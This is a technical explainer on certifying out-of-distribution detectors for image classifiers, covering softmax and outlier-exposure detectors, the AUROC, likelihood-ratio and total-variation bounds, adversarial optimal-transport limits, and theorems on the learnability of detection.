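# Certified out-of-distribution detection and the limits of separating similar distributions

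## What does it mean to certify an out-of-distribution detector?

Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list for every image it receives, even when the image shows nothing on the list. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags such images, so a person can check them or the system can switch to a safer default. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces both the name and the practice of testing detectors on images from another dataset to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016).

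Most work since then has tested detectors experimentally, by collecting outliers, running the detector on them and reporting how well it did. A certificate is instead a proved bound on the detector's behaviour under stated assumptions. But at least four different properties are called guarantees, and proving one usually establishes little or nothing about the others.

### The basic terms

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on its 50,000 training images, the distribution behind those images is the in-distribution, or P_in. An out-distribution, or P_out, is a source of inputs that the detector should flag. Two examples for this classifier are CIFAR-100, which holds photographs of the same size in a hundred other classes, and SVHN, which holds photographs of house numbers. The tester knows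 what P_out is, but the eventual user normally does not.

Informally, house numbers are a far out-distribution for CIFAR-10 because they look nothing like its images. CIFAR-100 is a near one because it has a class for pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has classes for trucks and automobiles. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for comparing detectors, defines near outliers as differing from the training data only in what they depict, and far outliers as also differing plainly in visual style or domain. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), applied the distinction to CIFAR-10 by looking at content. Content gave no clear dividing line for ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, so *OpenOOD v1.5* sorted those outlier sets by how poorly existing detectors did on them. "Near" is therefore a rough label that doesn't measure a particular distance.

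The definition of an outlier is not fully settled. Zhang and colleagues define it formally using pairs of an image and its correct label. A distribution is out-of-distribution if, for every δ below 1, some region of pairs holds more than δ of its probability and essentially none of P_in's. The two distributions of pairs therefore never overlap. But a detector sees only the image, and the same image can appear in both distributions with different labels. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits on handwritten letters. They point out that even people cannot tell some instances of "i" and "l" from digits, so no rule that uses only the image can classify all of these letters and digits correctly.

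Conversely, an input can have a label the classifier knows but look unlike the training data. A blurred photograph of a dog is an example if the training set contained dogs but no blurred photographs. Zhang and colleagues count such a photograph as in-distribution, so by their definition a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

The detector gives each input a score, high for familiar inputs and low for strange ones, and flags any input that scores below a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that it flags. The detection rate is the share of outliers that it flags, and the miss rate is the share that it accepts. Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also causes more false alarms.

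Researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn CIFAR-10 image gets a higher score than a randomly drawn house number, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

### Two simple detectors

A neural classifier computes one number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function:

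$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_l e^{f_l(x)}}.$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. With ten classes, it ranges from 10%, when the classifier assigns every class the same probability, to 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the confidence as the detector's score, which requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it.

The confidence is unreliable if read as a probability. In the same work, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But detection needs only the order of the scores. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, yet the AUROC was 95% because its confidence on CIFAR-10 images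 was usually higher. The order becomes less reliable as the outliers become more similar to the training data. For a network trained to tag parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% against tweets but only 61% against weblogs, whose style is closer to the newspaper's.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second ingredient, a training out-distribution. This is a large collection of images that stands in for the unknown outliers. For CIFAR-10 they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every CIFAR image from it. Training then minimises

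$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{train\text{-}out}}\left[H(U; p(x))\right],$$

where $P_{train\text{-}out}$ is the training out-distribution, $U$ is the uniform distribution over the classes and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The first term rewards correct labels on CIFAR-10. The second rewards a prediction spread evenly over all ten classes on the training outliers, and λ, which they set to 0.5 for images, fixes the balance. The score is still the softmax confidence, and only the network behind it has changed.

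The results for the running example, on outlier sets that played no part in training, were as follows.

| Outliers shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Softmax confidence | 91.8% | 28.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Outlier exposure | 98.4% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 87.9% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 93.3% | 28.0% |

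The improved detector has an AUROC of 93.3%, but most of its flags can still be wrong when outliers are rare. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, it must also flag 28% of the ordinary ones. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, then among 1,000 inputs it will flag nine or ten outliers and about 277 ordinary images, so only about 3% of its flags will be right. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare outliers are.

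Outlier exposure also depends on which outliers are used in training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 images with added noise did not help the network detect other outliers, and that the diversity of the outlier set mattered as well as its size. Even the large web collection barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier flag CIFAR-10 images, raising the AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%.

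### "False positive" has two meanings

Papers differ in which class they call positive, so readers need to check this before comparing them. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, treat outliers as positive, so a false positive is a CIFAR-10 image that the detector wrongly flags. In their 2016 image tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel described the in-distribution images as the positive examples, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector misses. They computed some of their measures with each class as positive in turn.

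The AUROC is the same whether outliers or familiar inputs are called positives, but the other common figure, "FPR95" (the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%), is not. If outliers are the positives, FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. If familiar inputs are the positives, it is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. These are different points on the detector's curve, and neither rate can be calculated from the other. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" are safer because their meaning doesn't depend on which class is positive. Papers also differ in the direction of their scores, with a high score marking an outlier in the notation of Zhang and colleagues but a familiar input in many other papers.

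### Why a good test score is no guarantee

Testing a detector on thousands of house numbers estimates quite accurately how often it will catch more house numbers from the same source. But the testers chose house numbers, and the estimate may not hold for other kinds of out-of-distribution input.

A detector's measured performance can depend heavily on which outliers are used to test it. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a density model, a network that estimates how probable each image is under the training distribution, on CIFAR-10 and used the estimated probability as the score. The AUROC was 100% against Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value is an independent draw from a bell curve, so a test on that noise alone would have made the detector look perfect. The AUROC fell to 44.2% against noise made up only of the values −1 and 1. It was 15.8% against images of house numbers, far worse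 than chance, because the model usually rated a house number as more probable than a CIFAR-10 photograph.

Benchmarks have also had more mundane faults. Zhang and colleagues list earlier studies that tuned their detectors on the same outliers they tested on, and outlier sets whose images had obvious artefacts that identified them as outliers. In the first version of their own benchmark, some classes appeared in both the training out-distribution and the test outliers, which reduced the problem to ordinary classification. The second version fixes these faults, but it still has the underlying limitation that a benchmark contains only outliers somebody thought to include.

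An attacker can also alter an outlier so that the detector accepts it. Bitterwolf and colleagues started with a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, to which a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure correctly assigned low confidence. They then searched for a copy with each pixel value changed by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found one on which the network was highly confident. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026), similar attacks with a larger limit of 8/255 per pixel reduced the average AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 to 3.76%. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the search may have missed a harmful alteration.

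### Four claims that go by the same name

The first kind of guarantee covers inputs very far from anything in the training data. Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. These networks provably grow more confident as an input moves away without limit in almost any direction. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, are among those who changed the architecture so that confidence provably falls instead. The proof assumes this architecture and does not cover moderate distances. Real outliers lie at those distances because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from CIFAR-10.

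A guarantee for a perturbation ball works much closer in. Take a particular outlier $x$, such as the chimpanzee photograph, and all the images $x'$ that differ from it by at most ε in every pixel value. The certificate is a number $c$ with

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{Conf}(x') \le c.$$

For one of their networks, Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the confidence stays below 22.7% everywhere within 0.01 of the chimpanzee image. If the detector flags every image with a confidence under, say, 50%, then no alteration within that radius can get this image accepted. The guarantee applies only to this image and to changes within the radius, as measured by the chosen norm. It doesn't cover a change of 0.02, or a rotation that changes pixel values by more than 0.01. A different photograph of a chimpanzee needs its own calculation, which may give a useless bound. Researchers often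 average such bounds over a test set to obtain a guaranteed AUROC, which covers alterations of those test images but still depends on which images the tester chose.

The third kind, a bounded false alarm rate, requires no outliers. We hold back $n$ familiar images as a calibration set, score them, and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score. If a new familiar image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most $k/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration images and $k = 50$, this bound is 5%, on average over possible calibration sets. The bound holds for any score, so it doesn't show that the detector catches outliers. A detector that ignores the image and flags 5% of inputs at random also has a false alarm rate of 5%, but it misses 95% of outliers. The assumption of a common source can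 also fail without anyone noticing. If the camera gets dirty and the photographs blur, they may still show dogs and trucks, but the bound no longer applies to them.

Users who worry about dangerous inputs mostly want the fourth kind, a bounded miss rate. The ranking argument would provide one if a sample of outliers were available for setting the threshold, assuming future outliers come from the same P_out. That assumption removes most of the difficulty, because a threshold that catches 95% of house numbers has no guaranteed detection rate for chimpanzees. Other ways to bound the miss rate require different knowledge about the outliers or the detector. Hendrycks and colleagues mention theoretical guarantees for detecting outliers by Liu and co-authors (2018), which assume that "a suitably powerful anomaly detector is available".

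A bound on the miss rate is useless by itself, because a detector that flags every input never misses. A useful guarantee must show that both the miss rate and the false alarm rate are low. When P_in and P_out overlap, no detector can bring both rates to zero, even if it is built with full knowledge of both distributions.

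## How well can any detector separate two known distributions?

Suppose we know P_in and P_out exactly. For any input $x$, we can then compute the densities $p_{in}(x)$ and $p_{out}(x)$, which measure how readily each distribution produces $x$. A detector that uses these densities optimally makes errors only on inputs that both distributions can produce. No real detector can perform better on the same two distributions.

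Even the best possible detector can separate two known distributions very poorly. In a simple example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Outliers follow N(0.5,1), the same curve moved half a standard deviation to the right.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

The best possible score is the likelihood ratio,

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)},$$

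which is high for familiar inputs and low for outliers. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that a rule of the form "flag $x$ if $\Lambda(x) < t$" has the highest detection rate of all rules with the same false alarm rate or a lower one.

The proof is short. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that the ratio rule flags, and let $A$ be the set that some rival rule flags. The quantity $t\,p_{out}(x) - p_{in}(x)$ is positive everywhere in $R$ and zero or negative everywhere else. Integrating it over $R$ therefore gives at least as much as integrating it over $A$. If $D$ stands for a detection rate and $F$ for a false alarm rate, this means

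$$t\,(D_R - D_A) \ge F_R - F_A.$$

If the rival has no more false alarms than the ratio rule, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the rival cannot have the higher detection rate. (When many inputs share the same ratio, the rule may have to flag some of them at random to hit a chosen false alarm rate exactly.)

In the example, $\Lambda(x) = e^{0.125 - 0.5x}$, which falls as $x$ grows. The best detector therefore flags every number above some cutoff, and no neural network of any size can do better on this problem. A cutoff of 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5% and catches 12.6% of outliers. To catch 95% of them, the cutoff must drop to −1.145, and the detector then also flags 87% of familiar inputs.

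Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the ratio to compare scores that real detectors learn. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs are outliers, the probability that $x$ is familiar is

$$p(in \mid x) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{in}(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p_{in}(x) + \pi\,p_{out}(x)}.$$

This probability increases with $\Lambda(x)$ for any value of $\pi$, so both scores rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. A network that learns to tell familiar inputs from training outliers estimates this probability. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, it would reach the ceiling if the outliers it encounters in use come from the same source as the training outliers.

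A density model scores an input by $p_{in}(x)$ alone, which ranks inputs in the same order as $\Lambda(x)$ only if $p_{out}(x)$ is the same for every image. It is therefore the best possible detector of uniform noise, but there is no reason to expect it to detect out-of-distribution photographs well. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues' density model did worse than chance at detecting images of house numbers.

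Outlier exposure doesn't quite aim at the likelihood ratio either. For $K$ classes, Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the confidence of an ideally trained network is

$$p(in \mid x)\left[\max_y p(y \mid x, in) - \tfrac{1}{K}\right] + \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

With ten classes, an image that is 90% likely to be familiar, but equally likely to be a cat or a dog, scores 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46. A second image that is only 50% likely to be familiar, but is certainly a truck if it is familiar, scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.55. The detector therefore ranks the second image as more familiar, even though it is more likely to be an outlier. In practice the difference mattered little, as several methods that use training outliers performed similarly when trained in the same way.

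### Total variation bounds the error and the AUROC

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. "The detector flags the input" is one such event. Its probability is $F$ under P_in and $D$ under P_out, so every detector satisfies

$$D \le F + \mathrm{TV}.$$

In the example, TV is $2\Phi(0.25) - 1 \approx 0.197$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) falls below $z$. The bound therefore implies that a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 24.7% of outliers. The true maximum for this example is about half that, because the bound has to hold for every pair of distributions with this TV. The bound equals the true maximum only when the cutoff is 0.25, where the two bell curves cross.

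| False alarm rate | Best possible detection rate | Bound from TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 20.7% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 36.6% | 39.7% |
| 40.1% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 87.4% | 95% | 100% |

If familiar inputs and outliers are equally common, a detector's overall error is the average of its false alarm rate and its miss rate:

$$\tfrac12 F + \tfrac12 (1 - D) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 (D - F) \ge \tfrac12 (1 - \mathrm{TV}).$$

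The rule that flags $x$ whenever $p_{out}(x) > p_{in}(x)$ reaches this minimum. In *Mimic and Classify*, Sen, Shanmugam and colleagues (2018) list both facts as folklore, along with an equivalent formula for the minimum error, $\frac12\int \min(p_{in}, p_{out})\,dx$, which is half the area the two curves share. In the example, the curves share about 80% of their area and the lowest error is 40.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

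A bound on the AUROC follows from the same inequality. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. This curve can't rise above $F + \mathrm{TV}$, and it can't rise above 1, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(F + \mathrm{TV},\, 1)\, dF = \frac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies this bound to detectors of machine-written text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions. An AUROC above 90% requires a TV above 0.55. A detection rate over 90% with a false alarm rate under 1% requires a TV above 0.89, so no detector can meet that standard if the distributions share 11% or more of their probability.

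For the two bell curves the bound is 0.678, while the best detector's AUROC is $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt2) \approx 0.638$. Other pairs reach the bound exactly. If familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and outliers from 0.2 to 1.2, TV is 0.2, and the bound and the best AUROC are both 0.68. The formula is therefore only an upper bound in general, although *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats it as the best detector's exact AUROC. To guarantee that good detection is possible, we need a lower bound, which is weaker than the formula. The best AUROC is at least $\frac12 + \frac12\mathrm{TV}$, or 0.599 for the bell curves, because the best detector's ROC curve never bends upwards and passes through a point where $D - F = \mathrm{TV}$.

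TV is often hard to compute. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) compares AUROC bounds that use a different measure of overlap, $\rho = \int \sqrt{p_{in}\,p_{out}}\,dx$, which has a simple formula for many common distributions. An older bound of this kind, by Shapiro, replaces TV in the TV bound with $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. That quantity is never smaller than TV, so the bound is looser, at 0.716 for the two bell curves.

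We don't know the densities for images, but a detector's test results give a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). For example, outlier exposure has a 95% detection rate at a 28% false alarm rate, so the TV between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is at least 0.67, apart from sampling error. A poor result doesn't give an upper bound, because a better detector might separate the distributions more accurately.

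### Feature extraction cannot raise the ceiling

Most detectors don't score raw pixels. They first pass the image through a network that turns it into a shorter list of numbers, called features. Such a step can never increase TV. Let $g$ be any feature extractor and $B$ any set of feature values. The event "$g(x)$ lies in $B$" is also an event about $x$, namely that $x$ is one of the inputs that $g$ sends into $B$. Every difference that the features reveal was therefore already present in the inputs:

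$$\mathrm{TV}\big(g(P_{in}),\, g(P_{out})\big) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{in}, P_{out}).$$

This is the data-processing inequality, which also holds when $g$ adds random noise. Sen and colleagues build a statistical test on the special case in which $g$ deletes one variable. They train one classifier with the variable and one without it, then check whether deleting it raises the error. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) uses the corresponding inequality for another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to derive its own limit on the AUROC.

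How much TV a feature loses depends on how well it preserves the likelihood ratio. In the example, keeping only the sign of $x$ reduces TV from 0.197 to 0.191, even though it discards the number's magnitude. Keeping only the absolute value reduces TV to 0.058, because large negative numbers, which suggest a familiar input, now look the same as large positive ones.

A good feature extractor can still bring a real detector closer to the limit, because real detectors learn from limited data and perform below it. Raising the limit takes more information about the source of the input, such as a sharper photograph, a second sensor or several inputs from the same source.

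### Rare outliers and unequal costs

The error of $\frac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$ applies when half of all inputs are outliers. If the share is $\pi$, the rule with the lowest error flags $x$ when $\pi\,p_{out}(x) > (1-\pi)\,p_{in}(x)$. Suppose that 1% of inputs are outliers. An input must then be 99 times more probable under P_out than under P_in before flagging it is more likely right than wrong. In the example this happens only when

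$$x > 2\,(\ln 99 + 0.125) \approx 9.4.$$

Fewer than one outlier in $10^{18}$ is that large. The Bayes-optimal detector therefore almost never flags anything, and its error is 1% because it misses almost every outlier. Among 10,000 inputs, moving the cutoff back to 0.25 would catch 60 of the 100 outliers but also flag about 3,970 familiar inputs, for a total of roughly 4,010 mistakes instead of 100.

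But counting mistakes treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, and someone who installs a detector usually thinks a miss is worse. If a miss costs $c_M$ and a false alarm costs $c_F$, the rule with the lowest expected cost flags $x$ when

$$\Lambda(x) < \frac{\pi\, c_M}{(1-\pi)\, c_F}.$$

If 1% of inputs are outliers and a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold on $\Lambda$ returns to 1 and the cutoff to 0.25. Counting each false alarm as one unit of loss, the detector's total loss on the 10,000 inputs is about 7,950, compared with 9,900 for flagging nothing or flagging everything. This 19.7% reduction is exactly TV. No detector can achieve a larger percentage reduction relative to the better of those two fixed policies, whatever the losses or frequencies. If a miss counts only 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best cutoff is about 3.4 and the detector catches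 fewer than two outliers in a thousand.

The curve of detection rate against false alarm rate depends only on the two distributions. Their frequencies and the weights given to each kind of error select a point on it, and varying $\pi$ from 0 to 1 traces out the whole curve.

### The ceiling when an adversary can move the outliers

Suppose an adversary sees each outlier and can move it by up to ε before the detector receives it. The detector is certain to catch an outlier only if it flags every point within ε of that outlier. Let $D_\varepsilon$ be the share of outliers it is certain to catch.

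To bound $D_\varepsilon$, we pair outliers with familiar inputs. A coupling is any way of drawing the two together such that each, taken by itself, still follows its own distribution. Consider an outlier that the detector catches wherever the adversary moves it. If its familiar partner lies within ε, the partner is inside the ball, so the detector flags it too and raises a false alarm. The only other possibility is that the partner lies further away than ε. Hence

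$$D_\varepsilon \le F + T_\varepsilon, \qquad T_\varepsilon = \min_{\text{couplings}} \Pr\big(\|x_{in} - x_{out}\| > \varepsilon\big).$$

Finding the best coupling is an optimal transport problem, the task of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here a move of up to ε costs 0 and any longer move costs 1. The lowest total cost, $T_\varepsilon$, equals TV when ε = 0. For larger ε, it is the TV that remains after the adversary has moved the outliers as close to P_in as it can. All the earlier bounds hold with $T_\varepsilon$ in place of TV, so the lowest error at equal frequencies is at least $\frac12(1 - T_\varepsilon)$.

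In the example the best attack moves every outlier to the left by ε, which turns N(0.5,1) into N(0.5 − ε, 1).

| Largest move ε | Remaining TV | Lowest error at equal frequencies | Best AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 40.1% | 0.638 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 42.1% | 0.611 | 10.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.119 | 44.0% | 0.584 | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 5% |

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved that the transport cost determines the lowest possible error exactly, so some rule reaches the limit. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof. Both papers study ordinary two-class problems in which the adversary moves inputs of both classes by up to ε. The adversary can therefore move two inputs to the same point if they are at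 most 2ε apart, so the transport cost counts only pairs further apart than that. Moving the outliers alone by 0.2 is equivalent to ε = 0.1 in their formulas, and Pydi and Jog's solution for two bell curves of equal width gives the same 44.0% error as the table. Pydi and Jog also show that the lowest possible error is 50%, no better than guessing, exactly when we can rearrange one distribution into the other without moving any part of it further than 2ε.

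These limits assume that an altered outlier still counts as an outlier, even if it becomes an input that P_in could have produced. That is reasonable when the change is too small for a person to notice. For larger changes, one could judge the detector by what the altered input now shows. Pydi and Jog note that a classifier that is always right about the altered input has zero error under that definition, so the limit disappears.

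Small adversarial changes can do far more damage when an input has many coordinates. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 0.1 for outliers. A single coordinate barely separates the two groups, but together the coordinates give a TV of about 0.89. An adversary who may change every coordinate by 0.1 can reduce TV to zero. Bhagoji and colleagues' general solution for bell curves shows the same effect. When the change per coordinate is limited, the adversary erases every difference smaller than the limit and shrinks the rest.

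They also computed the limit for real images. From each of three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7. They then searched for the largest matching between the two classes in which the images in each pair were close enough for an attacker to make them indistinguishable. Any classifier must get at least one image in each such pair wrong under attack. With changes measured by Euclidean distance, classifiers trained to resist attacks made more errors than the limit requires, and the gap grew with the size of the allowed change. On CIFAR-10 this training stopped working at distances above 1.5, although much larger changes would be needed to make the two classes indistinguishable.

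However, a calculation on 4,000 images can overestimate how far apart the classes are. Two finite sets of distinct photographs have no images in common, so with ε = 0 the method always gives a lowest error of zero, whatever the true distributions are. For larger ε, finite samples still give too large a separation on average.

### An estimated ceiling for certified classifiers

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) examines whether overlap between classes explains why provably robust classifiers remain inaccurate. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verification method proves that no change up to a given size alters the label. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, the best certified robust accuracy rose from 53.89% in 2017 to only 62.84% in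 2023.

Zhang and Sun's argument starts from blurred data, in which each input has moved to a random point in its perturbation ball. A classifier that is right everywhere in the ball is also right at that random point, so certified accuracy can't exceed the best possible accuracy on the blurred data. Blurring adds noise, so it can't reduce the lowest possible error, known as the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun calculated the increase for two artificial datasets of points in a plane, allowing changes of up to 0.15 per coordinate. The Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons, which consists of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, whose densities change more sharply.

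Blurring alone is a weak limit because random moves usually do little harm. In the two-bell-curve example, random moves of up to 0.2 reduce TV only from 0.197 to 0.196, while an adversary with the same range reduces it to 0.119. Zhang and Sun therefore also count as an error every input within ε of the boundary that the best classifier for the blurred data would draw between classes. This gives a ceiling of 85.72% on Moons, where their certified network reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10 the ceiling is 67.49%, less than five percentage points above the best published result.

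The CIFAR-10 figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the formula behind it isn't a valid upper bound in general. The formula assumes a particular boundary, and a classifier with a different boundary may be more robust. For the two bell curves with ε = 1, the formula would limit certified accuracy to about 26%, but a classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer. The formula may come close to a valid bound when ε is small.

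The densities for CIFAR-10 are also uncertain. Zhang and Sun know the densities exactly for Moons, but for CIFAR-10 they estimate them by placing a smooth bump around each sample image and adding up the bumps. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, and in so many dimensions the estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps, which can overlap where the real distributions don't. Bhagoji and colleagues, who did no smoothing, found their two CIFAR-10 classes very well separated when they limited how much each pixel value could change. Smoothing can overstate the overlap and omitting it tends to understate the overlap, so the true ceiling for CIFAR-10 remains unknown.

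Some researchers argue that real image classes hardly overlap. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression destroy information, and that human annotators gave varying labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images in one relabelling project. This is good evidence that some images are ambiguous to people, but it doesn't measure how much a change of 2/255 must reduce accuracy. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that need to be right only with high probability within the ball. It finds that the Bayes error still limits their accuracy, but only as much as it limits classifiers that must be right everywhere within a much smaller ball.

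The blurring argument applies directly to out-of-distribution detection, which is a two-class problem with P_in and P_out as the classes. The 67.49% figure does not apply, because it reflects how the ten classes of CIFAR-10 overlap with one another, and a detector can confuse cats with dogs without making a mistake, since both are in-distribution. A detector's best possible performance depends on how CIFAR-10 as a whole overlaps with the outliers, and estimating that overlap requires samples from P_out.

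## What can be guaranteed when the out-distribution is unknown?

The designer of a detector usually has many samples from P_in and none from P_out, so they cannot estimate the P_out term of the likelihood ratio. Any score they choose will do no better than chance against at least one out-distribution.

If the outliers come from P_in itself, a random outlier and a random familiar input are interchangeable, so the AUROC is exactly 50%. Now split the CIFAR-10 photographs at the median score. The AUROCs against the two halves average 50%, so they can't both exceed 50%. If no two photographs share a score, the AUROC is 75% against outliers from the lower half and 25% against outliers from the upper half. A detector with a fixed threshold has the same weakness, because it catches nothing from a source that produces only inputs it accepts. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath made the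 general point in 2021 that no detector can beat chance against every possible out-distribution.

High-scoring CIFAR-10 photographs arguably aren't outliers in any useful sense. But if we don't count them as outliers, we have to state which out-distributions each guarantee excludes.

### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define what it would mean to learn a detector from familiar inputs alone. They start with a set $\mathcal{D}$ of situations that the designer considers possible. Each situation $D$ consists of a P_in, a P_out and the share $\pi$ of inputs that are outliers. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled samples $S$ from P_in and picks a rule from a fixed set $H$, such as all the rules that a given network can compute. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of rule $h$ in situation $D$, which in the simplest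 case is the share of inputs it gets wrong. Detection is learnable if some algorithm and some sequence $\varepsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P_{in}^n}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } D\in\mathcal{D}.$$

The algorithm may still make errors, because it only has to come close to the best rule in $H$. However, the same $n$ must be enough in every situation. A parallel definition uses the AUROC instead of the risk.

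Ordinary classification can meet a requirement like this without restricting the distribution, because the training and test data come from the same source. But Fang and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal{D}$ contains every possible situation, detection isn't learnable for any $H$ containing two rules that flag different inputs.

The obstacle is overlap between $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$. Suppose $H$ contains a rule that accepts everything and a rule that flags everything. Accepting everything is perfect if outliers never occur, and flagging everything becomes nearly perfect as $\pi$ approaches 1. Familiar inputs contain no information about $\pi$, so the algorithm has to pick a rule that is close to the best for every $\pi$ at once. Such a rule needs a false alarm rate $F$ and a miss rate $M$ that both approach zero as $n$ grows. But the total variation bound implies $F + M \ge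 1 - \mathrm{TV}$, so no rule can do this if the distributions overlap.

The same argument applies even to an algorithm that knows both distributions exactly. Learning fails in the theorem because the algorithm does not know how common outliers are. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, fix the proportion of outliers, $\pi$, in advance and point out that detection can then be learnable for some overlapping distributions.

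The AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, and here the impossibility does come from not knowing P_out. Suppose P_in produces two images, $a$ and $b$, equally often. If the outliers are all copies of $a$, the best score ranks $b$ above $a$ and has an AUROC of 75%. If they are all copies of $b$, the opposite ranking is best and also has an AUROC of 75%. The training data are the same in both cases, and any single score has an average AUROC of 50% over the two, 25 percentage points below the best possible.

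### Disjoint supports are not enough

A natural restriction is that P_in and P_out have disjoint supports, meaning roughly that they never produce the same input. A rule that accepts inputs in the support of P_in and flags everything else then makes no errors, but the algorithm has to find this rule from a finite sample.

Fang and colleagues prove that it can't do so if $H$ has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in $H$ can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way, and in ordinary classification a finite one makes learning possible. The theorem also assumes that for every input, $H$ contains a rule that flags it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule in $H$ can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size typically meet these conditions.

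Garov and Chaudhuri prove a stronger result, with no limit on the rules or the number of training samples. Every algorithm has an expected error of at least $\pi(1-\pi)$ in some situation with disjoint supports.

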